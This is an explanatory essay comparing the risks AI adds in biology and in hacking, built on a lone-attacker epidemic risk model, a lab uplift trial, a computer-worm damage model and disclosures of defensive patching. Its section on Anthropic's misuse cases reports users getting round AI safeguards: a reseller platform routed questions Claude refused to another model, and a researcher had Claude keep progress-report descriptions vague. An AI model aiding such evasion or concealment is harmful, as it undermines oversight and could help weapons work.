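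These results don't rule out a real benefit. Only nine people finished, so on the main comparison, the success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The group with AI also did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of them grew human cells reliably, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely, at least for those models and users.

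The models in this trial were from the same generation as those that had made beginners four times as accurate on computer-based tasks. The results probably differed because the laboratory work required manual skill, patience and the judgement to recognise a bad answer. Some things were also easier for participants than they would be for an attacker, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and let them do the steps as separate exercises.

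Laboratory evidence on the models of late 2026 is thin. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites research showing that frontier models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known human virus. Before launching its Beam model, the company Reflection gave beginners five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus, using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this trial as too small for a statistically significant result, and its participants did no laboratory work. Comparing two AI models also can't show how much either adds to what beginners could do without AI.

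Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's 2025 models as well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic can no longer say the same of its current models, and as a precaution it has restricted a wide range of biology questions on the strongest ones.

### Viruses designed by AI

In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI to design a virus not seen in nature. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes this as the first use of generative AI to create a new organism. The team worked with viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people.

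The result shows that AI can design a complete, working viral genome, but not that it can design a virus that spreads from person to person and kills. A researcher can quickly see whether a new virus destroys bacteria in a dish, but laboratory tests are poor at predicting how a virus would spread among people. The result also doesn't show that a beginner could do the same, since specialists ran the project.

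According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers at several universities warn that training AI on data linking viruses' genes to how easily they spread could make dangerous viruses easier to create. The researchers also complain that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

### How likely is a lone attacker to start an epidemic?

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a risk model that uses test results of this kind to estimate deaths. The model covers attacks in which one to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, make and release a known virus. An attack counts as an epidemic if the disease spreads from person to person and kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Luca Righetti of GovAI also co-wrote the worm study and was a senior author of the Active Site trial.

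expected deaths per year = people × share able × share not stopped × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

He makes separate estimates for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. The table shows his central estimates, with an arrow to the new value where AI changes a figure. The last row is the product of the figures above it.

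| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would not be stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Number who try each year, per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack in a year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

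The estimates of how many people there are with the relevant skills or money are the most reliable, because governments publish figures on degrees and wealth. Even so, Righetti thinks there could be anywhere from 40,000 to 400,000 suitable PhDs.

The **share able** is the proportion of people who could make a virus about as complex as influenza in a working laboratory if nobody interfered. The plausible range is 5% to 50% for PhDs and 0.1% to 4% for science graduates. The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly: some thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought most beginners could manage with online courses. In a survey he used, the median answer was that 0.8% of science graduates would succeed after three months and 7% after a year. But he estimates that only about 8% of attackers who put in one month would carry on for twelve, so AI would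 have to speed beginners up a great deal to make many of them dangerous.

**Share not stopped.** An attacker also has to obtain materials (some companies screen orders for dangerous DNA), set up a laboratory, avoid the police and release the virus. In a database of past plots, about a fifth of individuals who sought a biological weapon got one. Righetti starts from similar rates and raises them, arguing that anyone capable of the laboratory work is probably competent at other things. His summary table labels this row as the share who *would* be caught or stopped. That must be a mistake, because a more detailed table labels almost the same numbers as success rates, which fits his totals much better.

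**Share who try.** This is the least certain input for people. For PhDs and science graduates, it could be about ten times higher or lower. At a rate of 0.03 per million, about one in 33 million capable science graduates makes an attempt each year. Righetti compared several kinds of evidence, including past terrorists who might have chosen an epidemic if they could have caused one, and plots to assassinate American presidents. He gives PhDs a rate ten times that of science graduates because they know more about the possibility and are more likely to succeed.

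**Chance of an epidemic.** Righetti estimates a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right design, and an 80% chance that the virus then spreads. Multiplying these gives 16%, which he rounds to 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%.

He estimates 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million, based on the history of natural outbreaks. The average depends heavily on rare disasters. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million, but leaving out epidemics that kill over 100 million people lowers that to 0.4 to 1.1 million.

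Without AI, the three groups together have about a 0.8% chance of attacking in a given year, and a fifth of that is 0.16%. Righetti's published estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15% (range 0.02% to 1.4%), or about once in 670 years. He puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year (range 146 to 35,000).

### What AI adds to the estimate

Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests and that no safeguards are in place. In the first test, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza-like virus within three months. In the second, it helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1% (range 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise to 14,000 (range 1,200 to 305,000).

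The increase comes mostly from people who pose little danger today. In the table, PhDs account for about three-quarters of the chance of an attack before AI but only about a fifth afterwards, when science graduates account for most of it. Nearly half of the increase depends on the assumption that twice as many beginners would try if they expected AI to help them succeed. Laboratory trials can't check this assumption, and without it the chance of an epidemic would rise to about 0.7% a year.

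The Active Site trial found no sign that AI had passed the laboratory test in 2025. Its margin of error barely includes a rise of ten percentage points, from 6.6% to about 17%. However, its tasks were easier than the one Righetti describes, so even a clear rise would not have shown that AI had passed.

In a more severe scenario, AI also helps discover a new virus that could cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. Righetti raises the estimated chance that an attack causes an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the estimated deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. Expected deaths are then about 50,000 a year, with a range from 3,000 to nearly a million.

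Multiplying Righetti's central figures, a 0.15% chance and 2.5 million deaths, gives 3,750 expected deaths, almost double the 2,000 he reports. This is probably because 2,000 is a median and 2.5 million is an average. Righetti drew values from his ranges 100,000 times and reported the middle result. For a skewed range from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, the median is about 1 million, but a few huge epidemics pull the average up to around 2.5 million. A 0.15% chance of 1 million deaths gives 1,500, which is much closer to the published result.

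The difference matters because expected harm is an average. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the skewed bell curve that Righetti uses for most of his inputs, their average is about four times their median. The average would then be roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with AI help in the laboratory and with planning. These averages depend even more than the medians on the most pessimistic combinations of assumptions.

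### Did other forecasters agree?

Righetti paid six specialists and five superforecasters to review the model and make their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI help in laboratory work and planning. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 (range 100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (range 550 to 250,000).

The specialists taken alone were less worried about AI. Their median estimate rose only from 5,000 deaths to 7,000, although their median chance of an epidemic tripled. This can happen because the medians for different questions may come from different people. For a scenario in which AI also discovered new viruses, their median estimate was 68,000 deaths, higher than Righetti's.

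These reviewers had all read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have drawn them towards his numbers, but some of their ranges still didn't overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen his reasoning. They split into two camps over whether any known virus design could start an epidemic, and Righetti gave their answers to that question little weight.

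Before the Active Site trial, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of beginners would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were too high, and the expected benefit of AI didn't appear. In hacking, by contrast, the forecasters in the worm study seem to have underestimated how fast AI would progress, so it would be a mistake to correct every forecast of AI risk in the same direction.

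### Why has there been so little bioterrorism?

Biological terrorism killed nine people worldwide between 1970 and 2019, according to a count cited by Righetti. Five of them died in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States. The chief suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher with expertise that hardly any terrorist has had.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a large scale and spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, so it turned to sarin, a nerve gas. In 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. They used a crude method of release, and a better one might have killed hundreds or thousands.

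Sceptics take cases like these as evidence that few people have both the ability and the motive for a biological attack. Nearly 10,000 people a year earn doctorates in biology and medicine in the United States alone, and almost none of them attack anyone. Most terrorists have no use for an epidemic, because it could kill their own supporters and because bombs and guns are easier to use. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State, for instance, told their scientists to work on weapons that don't spread from person to person.

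AI could increase the number of people with both the motive and the ability to start an epidemic, even if motives never change. Suppose that 20 people in the world are determined to start one, and that their skills are typical of science graduates. If 1% of science graduates could make the virus, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 could. If AI raised the share to 11%, the chance would be 90%. Most of the 20 would still fail, but it might take only one success to kill millions. Some attackers also have less reason to hold back than most organised groups do. A lone attacker may have no supporters to protect, and a doomsday cult may want everyone to die.

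The absence of a lone-attacker epidemic in the past 50 years is too little evidence to distinguish Righetti's estimate without AI from his estimate with it, but it does count against much higher figures. If the yearly chance had been 0.15% throughout that period, the chance of seeing no such epidemic would be 93%. At 1% a year it would still be 61%, but at 10% it would be only about 0.5%.

Public records probably also miss some attempts, because the police don't always publicise plots they stop. Some of Righetti's interviewees thought the true rate of American plots involving ricin, a plant poison, was at least 30 times the rate in public reports. Ricin is much easier to get than an epidemic virus and can't spread from person to person, so this estimate is better evidence that the records are incomplete than of how many people are trying to start an epidemic.

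Sceptics have a stronger case about practical skill. In the Active Site trial, more than nine in ten beginners failed even in a well-equipped laboratory. But more than half of those without AI learned to grow human cells, which many experts had thought would require a mentor. Five people finished the core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet. Experts have apparently overestimated how much some skills depend on personal teaching and underestimated how hard others are to learn.

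Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, so nobody can be sure whether lack of knowledge has prevented more. If the main barrier is that hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack, better AI will add much less risk than the model implies.

### Skilled groups and governments

Righetti's model leaves out the people who already have the most ability. He studied lone attackers partly because AI could change their chances most, and he suggests treating his estimates as a lower bound on total biological risk. A 2024 expert assessment he cites gave novices a 0–5% chance of making a pandemic virus, highly skilled individuals 55–75%, and "somewhat capable" groups 40–50%. A 60% chance of success can't rise tenfold, but AI could still save skilled people time or help them make something worse.

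Specialists disagree about whether experts or less skilled people pose the greater threat. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed feared a disgruntled virologist more than an untrained person with a chatbot. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts that Bettelheim and Owens describe, 70% thought AI already raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI making it easier for less skilled people and states to develop one.

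A well-funded attack can kill as many people as a pandemic even if the pathogen doesn't spread from person to person. In 1993 a US government study estimated that a large release of anthrax over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Such an attack would take about 20,000 times as much anthrax as the 2001 letters contained, and Righetti thinks only a fairly well-resourced group could produce that much.

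Governments have had such resources. He cites estimates that the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion on biological weapons and the United States about $700 million. Thousands of scientists worked in the Soviet programme, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A government may never use such weapons, for fear of retaliation or of infecting its own people, so its spending is better evidence of what it could do than of what it would do. Governments can also cause deaths by accident, as when anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979.

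The five misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involve this kind of skilled biology. All of them involved working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It banned the accounts it could identify and did not name the people, institutions or countries.

In one case, researchers using a platform that resold access to Claude asked for help with a grant application for a project to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. A military institute was to carry out the work. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests. In a second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Such work could help scientists spot a dangerous natural strain or help someone create one. The filters confined the researcher to older, weaker models, which Anthropic judged gave limited,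 mostly clerical help.

The other three cases got further. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for a study of how pox viruses evade the immune system. Two other researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, which can become medicines as well as poisons, and one of the two told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in official progress reports. The filters let most of this through by design, because they are meant to stop beginners from making known weapons and can't detect an expert's intentions.

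Anthropic sees these cases as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states often evade its controls to do work that could have military uses. It doesn't present them as evidence that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent. A 30-day check of activity linked to institutions in these states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgements without the details it withheld, and Anthropic sees only what passes through its own service. The platform in the first case was back within days of the ban, and its developer had set it up to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude refused.

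## Which is worse when hacking and biology are put on one scale?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ranked biology as a much greater risk than hacking in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He argued that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and that defenders may have a better chance of keeping up with attackers in computing than in biology. He was comparing ways for individuals and small groups to cause destruction, so his ranking doesn't cover everything a government might do with either ability.

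His first reason concerns what happens after an attack succeeds, so it isn't refuted by how much better AI has become at hacking since January. The risk models for lone-attacker epidemics and computer worms allow a rough test of it. Each estimates how much a particular advance in AI would add to expected harm in a year, but the epidemic model measures harm in deaths and the worm model in dollars.

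### Converting deaths into dollars

Government economists often put a price on preventing a death, for example when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They base the price on what people will pay to reduce their own risk slightly. If 10,000 people would each pay $875 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one death on average.

Righetti values each life at $8.75 million, a US government figure adjusted for inflation. The 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds in his model therefore come to $105 billion, which he rounds to $100 billion. The added damage in the worm model is $1 billion to $10 billion a year, so biology looks 10 to 100 times worse.

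The American dollar value of a life is high for an epidemic that would kill people all over the world, most of them much poorer than Americans. Righetti lists several lower values, including $3 million, based on valuing a year of life at $100,000 and assuming that each victim loses 30 years, and $1.3 million, based on adjusting for income. He labels the $3 million figure "preferred" in his appendix, but his headline result uses the American one.

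The table shows how the biology figure changes with the price and the forecaster. The reviewers' figure for added deaths is the difference between their median estimates with and without the AI advance.

| Whose estimate | Added deaths a year | At $8.75 million each | At $3 million | At $1.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 12,000 | $105 billion | $36 billion | $16 billion |
| All 11 reviewers | 6,000 | $53 billion | $18 billion | $8 billion |
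| The six specialists alone | 2,000 | $18 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |

Righetti's own estimate puts the harm from biology above the worm model's range of $1 billion to $10 billion, even at the lowest price. The specialists' estimate puts it above that range only at the American price. At the two lower prices it falls within the range, so hacking could rank as worse.

The specialists' row is the least reliable. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose by less than half. If expected deaths had tripled too, from 5,000 to 15,000, AI would add 10,000 a year, close to Righetti's figure. In the scenario where AI also helps discover new viruses, the specialists' estimates come to 63,000 added deaths a year, worth about $550 billion at the American price.

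Righetti gives a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion for his $100 billion estimate for biology. Central estimates of worm damage fall roughly between $1 billion and $10 billion. If biology is at the bottom of its range and worms are at the top of theirs, the two are equal at $10 billion. At the opposite extremes, biology is a thousand times worse. The true overlap is probably larger, because each central estimate for worms has a wide range of its own.

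The estimated harm from hacking is higher in the direct survey that Halstead and Righetti ran as a check on their model. The median cybersecurity specialist expected all data-destroying worms in 2026 to cost $15 billion without the AI advance and $67 billion with it. For the median superforecaster, the expected cost rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. These increases of $52 billion and $23 billion both exceed the $18 billion that the biology specialists' estimate gives at the American price.

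But Halstead and Righetti don't believe the survey's starting figures. Only two such worms have done at least $1 billion of damage since 2009, which suggests an average of about $1 billion a year, not $10 billion or $15 billion. If the respondents' starting figures were ten times too high but they were right about how much AI would multiply the damage, the increases shrink to about $5 billion and $2 billion, which are within the model's range.

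Two corrections make biology look worse by comparison. The table counts only deaths, but epidemics also close businesses and keep people from work. Righetti estimates that a typical pandemic costs the world economy about $570,000 for each person it kills. At that rate, 12,000 added deaths would mean about $7 billion a year in lost output, which is as much as the worm model's added damage, before putting any value on the deaths themselves.

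The other correction is for rare disasters, which the models' medians understate. Righetti's average is probably about four times his median. The worm estimates have narrower ranges, usually a factor of 10 to 100, so their averages would be only about 1.3 to 2.7 times their medians. Using averages for both would therefore multiply biology's lead by between 1.5 and 3.

Biology is the worse risk under most of these assumptions. It is easier to defend the claim that biology is about ten times worse than the claim that it is a hundred times worse, and a tie is possible.

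### Are the two models comparable?

Each model covers one narrow route to harm. Righetti's model covers only epidemics started by lone attackers or tiny groups, and the worm study leaves out spying, attacks that damage physical equipment, and everyday extortion and theft.

The worm model probably leaves out a larger share of the harm from hacking than the epidemic model leaves out of the harm from biology. Righetti points out that biological attacks that don't start epidemics would kill even 1,000 people a year only if more than ten attacks a year each killed over 100. No terrorists have come close to that, so for lone attackers, epidemics probably account for most of the expected deaths. In hacking, extortion and theft do damage every day, and AI could make them worse without anyone releasing a worm. Adding those losses would narrow the gap between hacking and biology in dollars, though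 perhaps not in deaths.

The models also assume different advances in AI. In one, 11% of science graduates can make an influenza-like virus, and in the other, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers can write an elite exploit. These advances aren't equally large, and one may come years before the other.

Hacking seems closer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that needed no click and gave complete control of a machine over a network. The exploit fell short of Halstead and Righetti's definition of elite only because FreeBSD, the operating system it attacked, runs on too few computers. But experts with large computing budgets ran that test, so it doesn't show what a moderately skilled hacker could do with the same model.

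For biology, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Tripling a 1% success rate gives 3%, far below the 11% in Righetti's scenario. The largest laboratory trial of 2025 models found no clear benefit. By January 2026, Amodei thought models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could help a science graduate with no biology degree through the whole process.

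A fair ranking would multiply each estimate by the chance that AI makes the advance that the estimate assumes. Suppose AI has already made the hacking advance and has a 10% chance of making the biology one next year. The $100 billion estimate for biology then falls to $10 billion, which is the top of the range for a worm. Someone who thinks the biology advance is ten years away could reasonably worry more about hacking until then, even if they accept every number in both models.

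Both models also assume that AI has no safeguards. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 do have them, so neither figure is a forecast for next year. Respondents in the worm survey thought safeguards would mostly hinder less skilled attackers. In Righetti's model, people without a biology doctorate account for most of the added risk, so effective safeguards could remove much of it. Their effect on the damage from worms is less clear, because the survey respondents disagreed about which attackers would cause most of that damage.

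Governments are the largest omission. Righetti leaves them out, although they have run by far the biggest biological weapons programmes. Halstead and Righetti include them as attackers but measure the damage they do only in dollars. In an attack discovered in 2015, Chinese hackers broke into the US government's personnel office and compromised security clearance data on millions of Americans. One estimate put the cost at $760 million, less than that of the WannaCry worm, but the cost of cleaning up computers is a poor measure of what that information was worth to a rival government.

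### Frequent damage and rare disasters

Better estimates would not remove all of these problems, because the two abilities cause harm in different ways. An AI system can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish using only software. When an intrusion costs a few hundred dollars, an attacker who fails can try again the same day or attack a thousand targets at once. AI can give good laboratory advice just as cheaply, but it can't make cells grow faster, and a biological attack still needs someone to get materials, handle them for weeks or months and avoid being noticed.

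Cyberattacks are therefore frequent, and researchers can learn from them. Righetti has no deliberate epidemic to learn from, so his reviewers were less certain the more their answers depended on events that haven't happened. Their typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, about a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and about a thousand for expected deaths.

The harm from a cyberattack depends heavily on the target. The same malicious program might cost a bakery a day's sales but delay a cancer patient's treatment at a hospital. An epidemic virus can cause widespread harm whoever it infects first, because each infected person can pass it on.

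Worms are a partial exception because they also spread by themselves, and much faster than any disease. Before a researcher found its off switch, WannaCry was doubling its infections about every 1.2 hours. But a worm can infect only machines with the flaw it exploits. In the worst of three scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019, a worm encrypted about 73 million computers, less than 4% of the world's total, and cost $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti put the rough upper limit on damage from a worm today at about $150 billion. Righetti's average epidemic kills 2.5 million people, which at $3 million per death comes to $7.5 trillion, 50 times that limit.

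Worms are far more likely than epidemics, however. With the AI advance, the median cybersecurity specialist gave a 41% chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 15%. Righetti's estimate for an epidemic is about 1% a year. Biology ranks first in his model because of a disaster expected in only about one year in 100, so a government that judged the risks by a typical year would count only the damage from hacking.

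Hacking and biology also differ in how many capable people want to do harm. Amodei argues that people skilled enough to release a plague rarely want to, because they probably have good careers and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will give the same skill to people with less to lose. In hacking, many capable people already want to attack, since skilled criminals have long been able to make a living from it, though AI may add to their number.

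Amodei takes most seriously the objection that few violent people may want to use biology, and that an attack would still take months of patient work. He replies that the motive has to appear only once, and that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have been patient before. But he thinks attacks probably won't come as soon as they become widely possible.

In Righetti's model, expected deaths depend heavily on how many capable graduates attempt an attack. If AI raised science graduates' success rate to 10% and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million capable graduates also tried each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year. His central estimate of the share who would try each year with AI is 0.06 in a million.

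### The case for putting hacking first

People who rank hacking first can point out that it is already happening. Amodei himself writes that AI has led cyberattacks outside the laboratory, some of them on a large scale and for state-sponsored spying, but that it hasn't led biological attacks. Hacking already has victims, while ranking a possible epidemic above it depends on a model of the risk.

Elite exploits also seem to be appearing more often. Halstead and Righetti had an AI model search Google's public list of zero-day exploits that attackers had used, and it found about four elite ones between 2020 and 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. They call this analysis preliminary. The known makers were governments, spyware companies and one prize-winning researcher, so the increase may have little to do with AI. Still, the increase suggests that the kind of exploit needed for a destructive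 worm is less rare than it was.

A flaw in widely used software also exposes every machine that runs it, everywhere at once. NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine, infected all the Windows systems in an American hospital network and nearly erased all the data of Maersk, a company with about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. One copy of a crucial Maersk system survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack. Without the power cut, the delays to food, fuel and medicine might have lasted much longer.

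In *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, makes one of the boldest claims for hacking. It argues that AI systems able to attack critical infrastructure entirely by themselves could be a new superweapon, threatening harm comparable with that of nuclear weapons. They might also be easier to get, because a copied AI model requires only computers, while a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large factories. This could upset the balance of power between countries.

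That description sets too low a standard for a superweapon. Human hackers already did as much in Ukraine in 2015, and the power was back within hours. To do damage on a nuclear scale, an AI system would have to hit many targets at once and keep them from recovering. GovAI's power grid study identified this kind of coordination as the main obstacle. Taking over one network, or even one power station, doesn't show that an AI system can do this.

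Hacking could also kill indirectly. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, argues in *How AI Could Enable Critical Infrastructure Collapse* that even a temporary loss of clean water, transport or electricity could kill people. It gives the example of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company that shut its pipelines after a ransomware attack and paid a $4.4 million ransom. But its examples mostly show economic damage, and it gives no death toll. Past attacks may have ended too soon to kill many people, so they are weak evidence about what a much longer failure would do.

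A cyberattack could also start a war. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), former American cyber officials tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack on US infrastructure. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, said the United States would respond to such an attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried that AI could both carry out attacks and detect them, and that people would have to decide how to respond based on its reports.

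Escalation is probably the most plausible way for hacking to kill as many people as a pandemic, because the deaths would come from missiles and bombs instead of broken computers. The threat of retaliation deters governments from attacking on purpose, but it also makes a mistake or a misread attack more dangerous. The officials' comparison doesn't help much with a ranking, since two events can be equally likely and both very unlikely.

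Finally, hacking can give attackers access to other dangerous abilities. Many respondents in the worm survey worried that skilled attackers would steal an AI model's files and remove its safeguards. They were thinking of exploits, but a stolen model could also answer questions about biology. Amodei also writes that powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, and that a government could use this to watch its whole population. He worries more about large organisations using AI to seize power than about individuals using it to destroy. He ranks biology above hacking as a risk from destructive individuals, but hacking could matter more when large organisations try to seize power.

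### How deadly would hacking have to be?

Hacking and biology can be compared by the number of deaths they cause, without putting a price on those deaths. A week-long blackout affecting 100 million people might kill roughly 4,000 of them, or perhaps many more. The table shows how often AI would have to cause an extra disaster of this kind to match the added deaths from biology.

| Deaths in each disaster | To match Righetti's 12,000 a year | To match the specialists' 2,000 a year |
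|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3 a year | 1 every 2 years |
| 40,000 | 3 every 10 years | 1 every 20 years |
| 1 million | about 1 every 83 years | 1 every 500 years |

The first row is very hard to believe, because no cyberattack on a power grid has come close to causing one such blackout, let alone three a year. The second row is also hard to defend on Righetti's figure, but one such disaster every 20 years is at least conceivable if AI learns to coordinate large attacks.

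The answer is much less clear in the last row. If a cyberattack could cause a million deaths, through a war or through months without power and water, AI would have to add only about 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an attack to match Righetti's estimate for biology, or 0.2 points to match the specialists' estimate. Nobody has good enough evidence to rule out an increase that small.

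There is also little evidence that such an attack is possible. Engineers would be working to restore power from the first hour, so the attackers would have to keep defeating them for months. An epidemic virus would go on spreading even if the person who released it did nothing more.

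## In which field can defence keep up?

Amodei's other reason for ranking biology above hacking is that defenders may have a better chance against hacking than against biological attacks. In January he wrote that there was "at least some hope" of defence keeping up with AI hacking if people invest in it properly.

AI can help both attackers and defenders in hacking and biology, so whether defence can keep up depends largely on what defenders must do to use that help. A software company can send a fix to its customers over the internet, but a health ministry has to get millions of vaccine doses made and injected.

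The balance also varies within each field. Halstead and Righetti point out that a government's classified systems are much harder to break into than a typical small company's, so no single answer applies to all of hacking.

### Finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix

Defending software takes three steps. Someone has to find a flaw, programmers have to write a fix (a *patch*), and everyone who uses the software has to install the patch.

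AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. Who gains more depends partly on whether the two sides find the same ones. If they do, attackers can no longer use the flaws they found once defenders fix them. Halstead and Righetti see some reason to think that automation will increase this overlap, but people who use different models or give them different instructions may still find different flaws.

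Once someone has found a flaw, AI helps defenders write the patch and attackers write the exploit. Both tasks draw on general programming skill, so AI may improve at them together.

AI speeds up installing patches less than it speeds up the other steps. A company may want to test a patch first, or wait until it can safely restart its machines. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of popular software may now do so within two weeks to three months, though they found little recent data. People can move faster in an emergency. In 2021, when attackers were already exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, owners patched 80% of servers within ten days.

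A patch also helps attackers, who can study what it changed to find the flaw. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch appearing. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that a real attacker needed nine hours to build an exploit for a newly disclosed critical flaw.

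Suppose a company takes 60 days to install a patch, and attackers need 30 days to turn that patch into an exploit. The company is then exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 59 days, even if AI also helped the software's maker write the patch in an afternoon.

Many organisations are slower than that. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* describes how the credit rating company Moody's analysed flaws that attackers were known to be using. In 2025, 60% of the organisations studied had at least one such flaw visible from outside their network. In any given month, close to 40% had one that was more than 45 days old.

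Old systems lengthen the delay. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya one to two months before the worms appeared. It knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, but some 400 million computers were still running older versions. Better AI can't help a maker protect machines that nobody updates, and some hospital and factory equipment stays in use long after its maker has stopped writing patches.

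Installing patches quickly doesn't help if attackers strike before a patch exists. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites figures from Google's security researchers showing that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the patch came out. That average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few that were exploited long before their patches could have skewed it. Still, it suggests that defenders often need to find flaws before attackers do.

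Defenders have their best opportunity before they release a product, when they can search their own code with AI and attackers usually can't see it. As newer software replaces older software, attackers should have fewer flaws to exploit. Halstead and Righetti estimate that this benefit would begin 6 to 12 months after a new AI tool appears, while the risk from worms would rise in the first few months. The experts in the Axios article expect defenders to wait longer, with gains coming two to three years after attackers automate their work.

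The long-run result is uncertain because people may also use AI to write far more software, which would contain new flaws. AI-written patches can introduce flaws too.

Some protections work without a patch. Requiring a second proof of identity at login makes a stolen password less useful, and security software can detect when one machine suddenly starts contacting many others. The NCSC thinks good security practice would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. Defenders can also disconnect infected computers and restore their files from backups.

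### What early access achieved in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but did not release the model to the public. It also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

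Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join.

The total then grew quickly. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws the project uncovered between April and July. The count comes from a survey of some of Anthropic's partners, and the company thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. But the count covers flaws found, and each flaw remains dangerous until people install a fix.

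It is easier to follow what happens in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a running count. The table compares the November count from Anthropic (2026) with the May count from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The May figure for possible flaws comes from Anthropic's update instead.

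| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

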